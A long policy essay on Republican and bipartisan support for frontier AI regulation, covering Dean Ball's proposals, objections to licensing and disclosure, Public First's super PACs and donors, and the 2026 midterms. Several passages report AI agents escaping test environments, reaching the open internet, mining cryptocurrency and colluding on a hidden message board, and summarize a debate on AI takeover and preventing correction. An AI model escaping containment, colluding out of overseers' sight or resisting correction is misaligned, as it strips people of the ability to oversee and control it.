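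He mainly argued that a person can doubt that superintelligence is near and still support the reporting requirement because of its "option value", a finance term for the value of being able to act later. As an invented example, suppose the reports cost all the laboratories together $50 million a year, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a report lets the government prevent $1 trillion in damage. The expected saving is $1 billion a year, or 20 times the cost. Even for a skeptic who put the chance at 1 in 15,000, the expected saving would slightly exceed the cost.

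Hammond's argument supports disclosure because disclosure costs little, but it gives weaker support to licensing. If a federal review delayed every new model by six months, the lost benefits could easily exceed $1 billion, and whether the review was worthwhile would depend on how likely a disaster was.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a six-month AI pause. Peggy Noonan, a newspaper columnist who once wrote speeches for Reagan, responded in *A Six-Month AI Pause?* that the pause should be longer, so that people could understand the dangers before the technology advanced further. She observed that nobody knew how to regulate AI, or even precisely what to regulate. She saw that as a reason to stop, whereas many Republicans have treated it as a reason to leave the industry alone.

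Noonan's proposal is stricter than a license because it would halt development before there was a finished model to review. It also has no clear end, since companies could always learn more about the dangers and she didn't say how much knowledge would be enough.

The replies at the time emphasized lost benefits and the weakness of existing models. *Should We Pause AI?*, in the Manhattan Institute's City Journal, cautioned that dire warnings might halt a technology with immense potential. Reason (2023) acknowledged that some thinkers feared a superintelligence that escaped human control, but pointed out that GPT-4 was not one.

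That was true of GPT-4. But in August 2026 Hammond wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had all reported AIs breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents had been on the open internet for six days before anyone noticed, and agents inside the company had been colluding on a hidden message board since early May. This suggests that the companies were still learning what their models would do after the models had done it, which was Noonan's complaint, though it doesn't prove that her pause would have been worthwhile.

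### Where does Dean Ball belong?

Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, opposes most of what safety advocates want, so he counts as a right-of-center supporter only if the category is broad. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he called himself a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy" and described the state as "a kind of tragic necessity". He argued against a ban on superintelligence in a debate with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Shapira, in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*).

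Yet he proposed a federal law much like SB 53 before California passed it. In *Here's what I think we should do*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Ball wanted frontier companies to publish one document explaining how they manage risk as their models become more capable and another describing how they intend their models to behave. The companies would have to keep the commitments they published, and employees could report violations to the federal government without fear of retaliation. Companies would not need government approval for the documents unless experience showed it was necessary.

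He also advised Republicans to replace Biden's order rather than simply repeal it, and to keep its reporting requirements for frontier laboratories, biological AI models and large data centers. He complained that the Biden administration had made the term "AI safety" too broad by stuffing years of unrelated "ethics" ideas into it, but he did not dismiss the danger as a left-wing invention.

In April 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggested that government-authorized private bodies should certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Later that year, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A startup would then be exempt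 even if it trained a powerful model.

Ball's economic argument starts from a market failure. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes a passage in which he imagined a criminal using an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic was then worth about $800 billion. Even if a court took the whole company, its value would cover only 16 percent of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company too little reason to prevent that harm. A libertarian can accept this argument without trusting regulators, because it assumes only that companies respond to the costs they expect to bear.

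Ball is much less worried about an AI that seizes power by itself. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, by alont, reproduces his reasons. He argues that taking over the world would require capital, an ability to handle systems that even a superintelligence can't predict, secrets that nobody can deduce from first principles, and a way past many human checks. Ball thinks that needing all of these makes a takeover highly unlikely.

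alont replies that weaker systems and ordinary criminals already get around these obstacles one at a time. In March 2026 an experimental agent from researchers linked to Alibaba escaped its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency, and engineers at the chipmaker TSMC had photographed some of its most closely guarded designs. The more important disagreement is about recovery. Ball expects people to correct AI's failures as they go along. alont thinks a sufficiently capable system could prevent the correction.

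A lot of policy depends on that disagreement. If people can recover from a failure, publishing plans and reporting incidents may be enough, because each report helps prevent the next failure. If they can't, somebody has to stop the dangerous model before it runs, because a report would come too late. The OpenAI escape doesn't settle the question, since the company regained control but took six days to do it.

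In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, where he is now Head of Strategic Futures, according to Furman University's *AI in America*. Critics can discount what he has written since, but the job doesn't explain his earlier views. He had proposed something similar to SB 53, which OpenAI opposed, months before the bill existed.

Dean Ball discussed his move to OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He spoke well of the transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws, although in 2024 he had called federal preemption an urgent priority. He also expected the most consequential decisions to concern models that companies use internally before release, when rules that take effect at release don't yet apply. He was interested in having the Federal Trade Commission assure companies that a narrow agreement to slow down would not count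 as a cartel. This assurance would remove a legal obstacle to a slowdown without requiring one.

Ball belongs among the supporters of frontier-risk rules because he wants binding duties on frontier developers and has written the statutory language for them. He supports disclosure but opposes licensing, so calling him an ally of the Humans First signers, who wanted government approval of each dangerous model, would misrepresent both.

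### Objections to licensing

Libertarians have mostly criticized requirements for government approval. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute wrote *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) when some Trump officials were talking about regulating AI "like an FDA drug", meaning that no company could sell a model without permission. He argued that nobody in government 30 years ago predicted online shopping or the small businesses that depend on it, and that regulators who put safety first at all costs would have prevented much of it. He thought the voluntary testing agreements at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already gave the government early warning.

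The comparison is weaker for frontier models than for websites. A bad website in 1996 could do only limited damage before someone took it down, whereas Londono himself accepted that the new models could let an amateur launch a large-scale cyberattack. But he was right that regulators notice the harm they fail to prevent more easily than the products that never appear.

The James Madison Institute, a right-leaning think tank in Florida, warned that officials who can block a model can also demand concessions for releasing it. It imagined them asking a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Conservatives who remember Democratic officials pressing social media companies to remove posts have reason to take this danger seriously, and so do Democrats while Trump is president.

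Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argued that something like this had already begun. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) described the terms on which the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic. The company agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Rinehart concluded that a company's freedom to release a model now depends on "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power".

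His account is persuasive, but it can also be used to argue for legislation, because the administration did this without any licensing law. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the administration had no authority to make companies submit their models for vetting, and proposed a voluntary route. In June the administration found leverage through export controls. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blamed "the absence of actual regulation" for the White House's handling of Mythos, which was improvised and without fixed thresholds. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal might leave officials with less power than they have taken without one, so conservatives who want a small state can't assume that blocking every bill will achieve it.

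The objection about competition with China also applies mainly to licensing, because waiting for approval takes time. A June 2026 WCBM opinion article warned that overregulation would weaken the United States economically and militarily. It compared AI to nuclear power, which public fear after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had held back for decades.

An essay in American Affairs had used nuclear history to reach the opposite conclusion. The essay argued that the United States did not let every entrepreneur with venture capital open a weapons laboratory during the arms race with the Soviet Union. It also claimed that the government had tested its bombs over uninhabited Pacific atolls, but the government also set off about 100 above ground in Nevada. Still, the country kept tight control of the technology while competing in it. Whether a reactor or a warhead is the better comparison depends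 on the AI model. Requiring a license might be worth some delay for a model that can help make a pathogen, but probably not for every good coding assistant.

Large companies can also afford to wait for a license, while a startup may run out of money. Audits have a milder version of the same problem, and the auditors' independence is also in question. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a reply to Ball from a law-and-economics site, questioned how independent the proposed "independent verification organizations" would be. The FRONTIER Act, the main Republican bill in the House, relies on verifiers of this kind, so the criticism applies to it too.

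### Objections to disclosure

These objections are much weaker against a disclosure law. Publishing a safety framework doesn't delay a release, and California's SB 53 lets companies leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, so a Chinese rival learns little. The law's heaviest duties don't apply to startups, and the reports it requires don't give officials the power to hold back a model.

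Two replies do apply to disclosure. In one, Londono argues that voluntary cooperation is enough, because a company that already shares its models with government testers has little need of a law requiring it to publish a plan. But voluntary arrangements work worst with the companies that most need watching. The best evidence against his view is xAI, which released Grok 4 before publishing either the final safety framework it had promised or the customary safety report.

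The other comes from the WCBM article, which observed that federal regulation is rarely temporary and is harder to repeal than to prevent. On this view, a disclosure law is dangerous because of what Congress might add later. The worry has some basis, since even Hawley's testing bill looks ahead to permanent oversight and possible licensing.

An expiry date, like the one in Hawley's bill, would partly address the worry that a disclosure law might grow. But a conservative who rejects even a temporary law for that reason has to accept a different risk. After a disaster, a frightened Congress could go straight to licensing without the information that several years of reports would have given it.

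## Which bipartisan safety groups did Republicans help found?

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First in November 2025. Their network supports candidates in both parties who want AI safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, an early Tea Party organizer, is chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, and Mark Beall, a Pentagon official in Trump's first administration, runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network. Both groups work on frontier risk. Stewart is the clearest case of a Republican founder, since Steinhauser's and Beall's roles don't establish that they founded their groups.

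### How Stewart came to AI

Stewart flew rescue helicopters and B-1B bombers during 14 years in the Air Force, and later wrote techno-thrillers. He served in the House from 2013 until 2023, when he resigned to help care for his wife. His record makes him an unlikely recruit to a Democratic cause, or to regulation in general. He compared Trump to Mussolini in 2016 but became one of his most dependable defenders, and he voted against both articles of impeachment in 2019. He also tried to repeal Obamacare and to open the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisory board to industry experts.

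Stewart told Deseret News that his interest in AI came from his work on the House Intelligence Committee. The committee helped approve Project Maven, which brought AI into military intelligence, and Stewart said the work showed him both the technology's risks and the importance of beating China. He listed three concerns: "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released". Only testing is a frontier-risk measure. His interest in child safety was older, and in early 2023 he had proposed keeping children under 16 off social media.

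Stewart was "disappointed" that the White House had stopped Utah's HB 286, but he welcomed the administration's later requests for early access to new models. Hawley similarly disagreed with Trump about state law but praised part of Trump's policy that September.

Stewart and Carson started their network to oppose Leading the Future, a group of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Leading the Future had launched three months earlier with about $100 million from investors and technology executives. The two former congressmen set a goal of raising $50 million, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. Stewart said in their press release that oversight of AI "isn't a partisan issue". Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that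 they had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026.

### One nonprofit and three super PACs

Public First consists of four organizations with different legal powers.

| Organization | Legal form | Whom it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Lawmakers and policies in both parties, mostly through issue advertising and advocacy |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Republicans |
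| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Democrats |
| Public First PAC | Super PAC | Both parties, largely by passing money to the other two |

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can do some political work and generally doesn't have to name its donors. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections, but it must report its funding sources and can't give to candidates or coordinate with them. A donor can therefore give to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), which can pass the money to the super PAC Defending Our Values to buy a commercial for a Republican in Utah. The super PAC's filing would list Public First Action as the source. Stewart runs Defending Our Values, which registered on November 25, 2025, according to Citation Needed.

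Separate super PACs also let the network tailor its message to each party's voters. In New York's 12th District, Jobs and Democracy supported Alex Bores, the Democrat who had cosponsored the state's RAISE Act. One of its ads, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, told Democratic voters that "right-wing billionaires" were propping up immigration raids and wanted to buy the seat. Meanwhile, Stewart's PAC was asking Texans to nominate conservative Republicans. A Republican who saw both groups' ads might reasonably wonder what the network stood for.

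Leading the Future is set up the same way, with American Mission for Republicans and Think Big for Democrats, and it adapts its messages just as freely. Think Big attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, even though a Palantir cofounder was helping to fund Leading the Future.

Public First's spending has leaned Democratic, mainly because of Bores. By late October 2026, its super PACs had spent about $7.4 million in Republican contests, including attacks on two candidates, and at least $13 million to support Bores, who lost. Transfers within the network also favored Democrats. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Public First PAC sent $740,000 to the Democratic PAC and $300,000 to the Republican one. In the second quarter, the Democratic PAC received about $13 million from the network,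 and the Republican PAC ended the quarter with under $315,000 on hand, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Excluding spending on Bores, Republicans received substantial support from the network. Stewart's PAC spent at least $500,000 on each of seven Republican candidates.

### Steinhauser and Beall

Steinhauser entered national politics through the Tea Party, the movement against federal spending that began in 2009. He worked for FreedomWorks, a small-government group, and helped organize that September's taxpayer march on Washington. He later managed Senator John Cornyn's 2014 reelection campaign in Texas and became a Republican consultant.

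The Alliance for Secure AI began work in 2025 and tries to persuade the public and lawmakers. It has taken positions on federal frontier AI bills, and Steinhauser talks openly about catastrophe, as he did in Townhall. He has a Tea Party background, as does Amy Kremer, whose letter to Trump he signed.

Beall worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center during Trump's first term, then cofounded Gladstone AI, a consultancy. In 2024 Gladstone published a report on catastrophic risk that Biden's State Department had commissioned. The report proposed a legal limit on the computing power companies could use to train a model, and recommended that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights. These ideas are stricter than anything in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Beall left Gladstone in 2024 to run Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, well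 before Public First existed.

At the AI Policy Network, Beall lobbies Congress to prepare for AI that equals or surpasses human abilities. This work clearly concerns frontier risk, but his party affiliation is less clear than Stewart's or Steinhauser's. He held a Pentagon job under Trump, which doesn't establish that he is a Republican, and unlike them he did not build his career in Republican campaigns.

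Conservatives have also organized without Democratic partners. Nine groups, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and American Principles Project, have representatives on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass chairs the council. The alliance's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* announced plans to spend at least $10 million in a year and traced the group's origin to earlier fights over children's safety online. The alliance's chairman, Tim Estes, spoke of human dignity and of not treating children as "fodder" for billionaires' dreams. The alliance is more plainly conservative than Public First, but it grew out of concerns less related to frontier risk.

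### Children in Tennessee, chips in Nebraska

Public First began advertising for Republicans in February 2026. Public First Action ran a commercial in Tennessee that praised Marsha Blackburn, who was then running for governor, for the Kids Online Safety Act and her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Defending Our Values advertised for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wants to keep advanced AI chips away from foreign adversaries. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* described both ad campaigns.

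The Blackburn advertisement had some connection to catastrophic risk through her AI bill, but the Kids Online Safety Act has none. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* called Ricketts an outspoken advocate of AI safety, but the PAC advertised his position on chips, and export controls impose no safety requirements on American labs.

In Texas, Stewart's PAC supported two military veterans in the March 3 Republican House primaries, Carlos De La Cruz in the 35th District and Alex Mealer in the 9th. Both went to runoffs on May 26. By then, the PAC's spending for De La Cruz had risen from almost $480,000 before the March vote to about $1.5 million.

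The Texas Tribune (2026) compared the candidates' statements on AI. De La Cruz's website supported developing AI and cryptocurrency but also called for tighter chip export controls and better security at AI laboratories. The security proposal overlapped modestly with the frontier agenda, because SB 53 calls for companies to plan how to protect models from theft.

The choice of Mealer is harder to explain. She wanted "uniform regulations across the country" and promised to help write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override burdensome state AI laws, while Public First Action lists protecting states' authority over AI among its priorities. Carson has said he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach, and Mealer did say that national rules should include safeguards. Still, Leading the Future could have endorsed most of her statement.

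The network spent its North Carolina money, about $1.6 million, on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who ended primary night just over 1,000 votes ahead. Leading the Future spent $500,000 there on a Republican, Laurie Buckhout, who won her primary. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) counted two March contests for Leading the Future in Texas, and the group won both, with Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann.

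The table covers the four Republicans whose positions on AI are clearest among those whom Stewart's PAC supported. The amounts run to late October.

| Candidate | Spending in support | Position or work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz, Texas | $1.49 million | Chip export controls, security at AI laboratories, support for AI development |
| Celeste Maloy, Utah | $998,000 | Go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House on AI |
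| Alex Mealer, Texas | $646,000 | One national standard with safeguards, in line with Trump's framework |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska | $262,000 | Limits on adversaries' access to AI chips |

The PAC also spent about $500,000 to $960,000 each on Rhett Marques of Alabama, Scott Singer of Florida, Kevin Hern of Oklahoma and John Cowan of Georgia. None of the eight candidates sponsored any of the main frontier AI bills in Congress. Most had never served there, but Ricketts, Maloy and Hern were sitting members and could have done so.

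### Nearly $880,000 for a former employee

In early June 2026, Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 in a week on ads for U.S. Representative Celeste Maloy in her Republican primary against Phil Lyman, a former state lawmaker. Deseret News ranked the PAC's spending on Maloy as the eighth largest by an AI group on any candidate in the country.

Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and won his seat after he resigned. Stewart said the PAC had interviewed her about AI legislation like any other candidate, and Maloy pointed out that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups. But their history gave Stewart reasons to want her in Congress before he had a super PAC, so her case is a poor test of what Public First looks for in a Republican.

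Her work on AI is also hard to classify. After the White House stopped HB 286, she carried messages between the White House and Utah's lawmakers, who wanted to explain the state's approach. She may have done this because she supported the bill, or mainly to keep peace within the party.

Stewart was offering Republicans protection from the industry's money, but Lyman described the PAC's support as more industry money and used it against Maloy. He said she should have mentioned the PAC when she defended data centers in a debate, and he told Deseret News that voters could see "they're buying your steak dinner". Defending Our Values takes no position on data centers. But to a voter who distrusts technology companies, a PAC backed by Anthropic can look much like one backed by OpenAI's president.

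### The $15 million campaign and the overlap over Donalds

Public First Action's largest announced effort for Republicans was a $15 million project to support lawmakers who had backed AI guardrails. It began with more than $7 million in advertising featuring Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. The full budget was about twice what the network's super PACs had spent in Republican contests by late October.

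The word "guardrails" is broad enough to cover both Hawley and Cotton, but only Hawley sponsors one of the main frontier-risk bills. Cotton is better known for trying to keep advanced chips out of China, a goal many Republicans share without having a view on whether American models are dangerous.

Donalds is the strangest choice. He was running for governor of Florida, where Ron DeSantis had spent months pressing for state AI rules against the White House's wishes. Leading the Future had already committed $5 million to his campaign. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a reprint of an NPR report, also describes the group's funding of a PAC that supported him. The safety network promoted Donalds as a supporter of guardrails, while Leading the Future promoted him as an ally against a patchwork of state laws.

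Both descriptions could be true, because a politician can favor federal safeguards and oppose state ones. Public First may also have wanted a good relationship with a likely governor, or hoped that public praise would keep his support. But its support for Donalds isn't strong evidence that he wants frontier-risk rules, because the industry's main network also found him acceptable.

Donalds is the clearest case of overlap between the two networks, which generally chose different Republicans in the congressional primaries. Besides Gober, Steinmann and Buckhout, Leading the Future supported Jace Yarbrough and Tom Sell in Texas, and it promised $1.5 million to help Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, Fox News reported. None of them appears among the candidates Stewart's PAC supported.

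Republicans also faced pressure from Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that David Sacks backed. It planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. A Republican who wanted to please everyone had an incentive to support safeguards in terms the White House could accept, as Donalds and Mealer did.

### Why the commercials avoid catastrophe

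NBC found that the early commercials for De La Cruz and Mealer did not mention AI. Neither did the one for Foushee, which presented her as a progressive who would stand up to Trump. Leading the Future also avoided the subject, and its commercial for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" who knew how to win a fight. When Public First advertised a Republican's work on technology, as in Tennessee and Nebraska, it emphasized children's safety and chips.

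Stewart spoke similarly when he announced the $80 million total in June, saying that protecting children, defending workers and keeping advanced technology from adversaries like China "are not partisan issues". He did not mention model testing, which he had named to Deseret News that month as one of his three concerns.

Carson told NBC that the network advertises on other subjects because AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and people care more about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy works for anyone besides technology billionaires. He considered those worries inseparable from AI. Groups that care about Israel, cryptocurrency or the environment also often advertise on whatever subject will win the race.

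This is sensible campaigning, because a super PAC that already has a sympathetic candidate only needs to get that person elected, and an ad about escaped AI systems might frighten voters without helping the candidate. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits", not to change anyone's mind.

Public First's questionnaire for candidates is therefore a better guide to its aims than its ads. It covers transparency, national security risks and whistleblower protection, along with children, jobs and the balance between state and federal power. Public First Action also wants companies that build advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. This is a frontier-risk agenda, though little of it appeared in the ads.

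But the approach has a drawback for anyone who wants Republican votes on a frontier AI bill. A candidate who wins with commercials about Trump and immigration has no mandate to regulate AI laboratories, and has not learned whether primary voters would tolerate it. Candidates do usually notice who spends on their behalf, Ian Vandewalker, an expert on political money at the Brennan Center for Justice, told The Texas Tribune. Public First's commercials can therefore make a Republican more willing to listen to the group without persuading Republican voters that AI could be catastrophic.

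Advocates can raise the risk of human extinction with conservatives directly. A 2025 issue advertisement on Fox News and Newsmax used a clip from Ted Cruz's podcast in which he asked Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk answered, "Likely 20 percent." A second version, for CNN and MSNBC, focused on jobs and used clips of Bernie Sanders and the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein. Whoever chose the clips evidently thought conservatives would listen to a warning about extinction if it came from Musk and Cruz. However, the advertisement wasn't promoting a candidate, so losing some viewers mattered less.

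### November

Both networks largely stayed out of the close races for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress.

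Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

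Public First's side of the Republican Party also had a poor night. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans with support from either network lost. The simplest explanation is that Democrats had a good election. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with results. Her count combines two industries with different aims, so it can't show whether voters punished or rewarded candidates for their views on AI safety.

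Ricketts defeated Dan Osborn, an independent, in one of the few competitive contests that went the way the technology industry wanted. But Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, spent almost $13.5 million against Osborn, according to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. That was more than 50 times what Public First's Republican PAC had spent for Ricketts by late October. Fairshake wanted to keep Ricketts on the Senate Banking Committee. One of Fairshake's largest donors is Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that also helped start Leading the Future.

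## Do their funders make these Republicans a cover for Democrats?

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, explains organizations like Stewart's by arguing that rich Democrats pay Republicans to make AI safety look bipartisan. It made this argument in *The $43 Billion Machine*, published in late April 2026 according to the group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). The Washington Examiner quoted two of the main passages. One accused the safety movement of retaining half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". The other said the pattern was to "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while the staff, donors and agenda remain "overwhelmingly Democratic".

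The strongest version of this accusation could be true even if everyone involved is honest. Donors who want an AI law while Trump is president need Republicans to ask for one, so they can look for conservatives who already worry about AI and give them staff and advertising. Those conservatives would be sincere, but Congress would overestimate how many others agree with them. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, made this argument about Bannon and Beck in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. He accepted that their fears might be genuine, but wrote that the organizers had "harvested" these views rather than built them.

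### How the $5.9 billion adds up

Most of the $43 billion in the title hasn't been spent yet. The Bull Moose Project counts $37.8 billion in public pledges and expects tens of billions from Anthropic's seven cofounders, who have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That promise doesn't commit them to political causes.

The other $5.9 billion covers six years of past giving. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving and more than $611 million in political donations. If those two amounts don't overlap, about $1.4 billion is left for everything else, including lobbying and "dark money" (political spending by groups that don't name their donors).

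The largest part, Coefficient Giving's $3.9 billion, is the least relevant because much of it funds work unrelated to AI or elections, such as global health and farm animal welfare. Weiss-Blatt, another critic of these donors, put their spending on AI risk at just over $1 billion, about a sixth of Bull Moose's total. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, wrote that $6 billion had gone to "Democrats and left-wing causes", which is true only if those causes include global health work such as fighting malaria.

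Bull Moose has also defined its 99.8 percent figure in two ways, and it is unlikely that both are right. In its summary, the figure is the share of the whole donor class's $611 million that went to Democrats, while in Buzzetti's announcement it is the Democratic share of donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

The first version depends heavily on whom Bull Moose counted. Its donor class includes Reid Hoffman and the Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings, both longtime Democratic donors. It can't include Musk, although he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Bull Moose lists as part of the network. Adding the $250 million he spent on the 2024 election would cut the Democratic share to about 71 percent. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he gave Republicans $276 million between July and October 2026,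 and adding that as well would cut the share to about 54 percent. Musk isn't an effective altruist, so leaving him out is defensible, but much of Hoffman's political giving had as little to do with AI as Musk's.

Still, the donors whom critics most often name do favor Democrats. Bull Moose counts $135 million in political donations by Moskovitz, none of it to Republicans. Anthropic's employees gave most to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the Democrats behind New York's and California's frontier AI laws, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. But Shultz found that Anthropic cofounder Tom Brown has begun giving to Republican causes.

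The Bull Moose Project is also a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors secret, and it isn't public who paid for the report. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the group shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute. A former Trump chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. These ties place Bull Moose close to the president but don't identify a donor with a stake in AI.

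### Where Humans First came from

The accusation has much better support in the history of Humans First, whose letter to Trump is some of the clearest evidence of conservative concern about catastrophe. Joe Allen, the *War Room* commentator, says he began discussing such a group in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in California. Transformer reported these details in *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

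The center also lent Humans First money. Amy Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan and declined to say how large it was. By early 2024 the center had received more than $10.5 million from Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the connection.

Humans First began with a left wing and a right wing. The center's staff asked Brendan Steinhauser and others who could lead the right wing, and Steinhauser recommended Kremer. Alexander McCoy, who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing. About 75 New Yorkers attended a meeting in a Manhattan church in March, according to NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks shared Schachtel's essay on X and called the group "a censorship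 power play". Musk called the essay "troubling", even though Hendrycks, the center's director, had advised Musk's company on safety.

A month later Humans First became a group of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer, and its left wing began to split off. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the two sides talked and worked too differently to share an organization. Transformer's reporter thought attacks from Trump's allies were also a significant cause. Both explanations are plausible, but the second would be awkward for Humans First, because it would mean the group changed how it presented itself to suit the audience it wanted to persuade.

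Kremer denies taking Moskovitz's money, and she says he had not donated to the center for several years. The grants that Transformer counted began in November 2022, so "several" is an exaggeration. A loan from an organization he helped to build is also indirect support, even if none of his money reached her. The center responded on X that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, "the better", which was an odd answer from a group with that funding history.

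### Public First's named and unnamed donors

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but barred the nonprofit from using it to influence federal elections. Neither disclosed this restriction until April, when a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Reporters had widely assumed that the money would pay for election advertising. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* suggested that the silence had helped Public First, because politicians thought it had more to spend on campaigns than it did.

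In July Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action another $20 million and said that neither gift could be used to influence a race for federal, state or local office. But the gifts can still raise the amount the group may spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) can't make election work its main activity, and lawyers usually take this to mean less than half of its spending. Under that interpretation, if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost another $40 million from other donors on elections.

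Those other donors are mostly anonymous. Public First Action announced in June that it had raised more than $80 million. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had made only its first gift by then, so at least $60 million had come from other donors.

The super PACs do have to name their sources, but the source is often Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* tracks $12.9 million in donations to the three super PACs. About two-thirds of it appears to have come through the nonprofit, and nearly a quarter from Anthropic's staff. The list is incomplete, since the same page counts $23.3 million in spending. These are the largest donors it names:

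| Donor | Employer | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California, Berkeley | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |

Axios found that Stewart's Republican super PAC reported first-quarter gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe. None of them is a prominent Republican donor, but that doesn't show they gave to help Democrats. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, gave the same reason in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). He has supported candidates in both parties.

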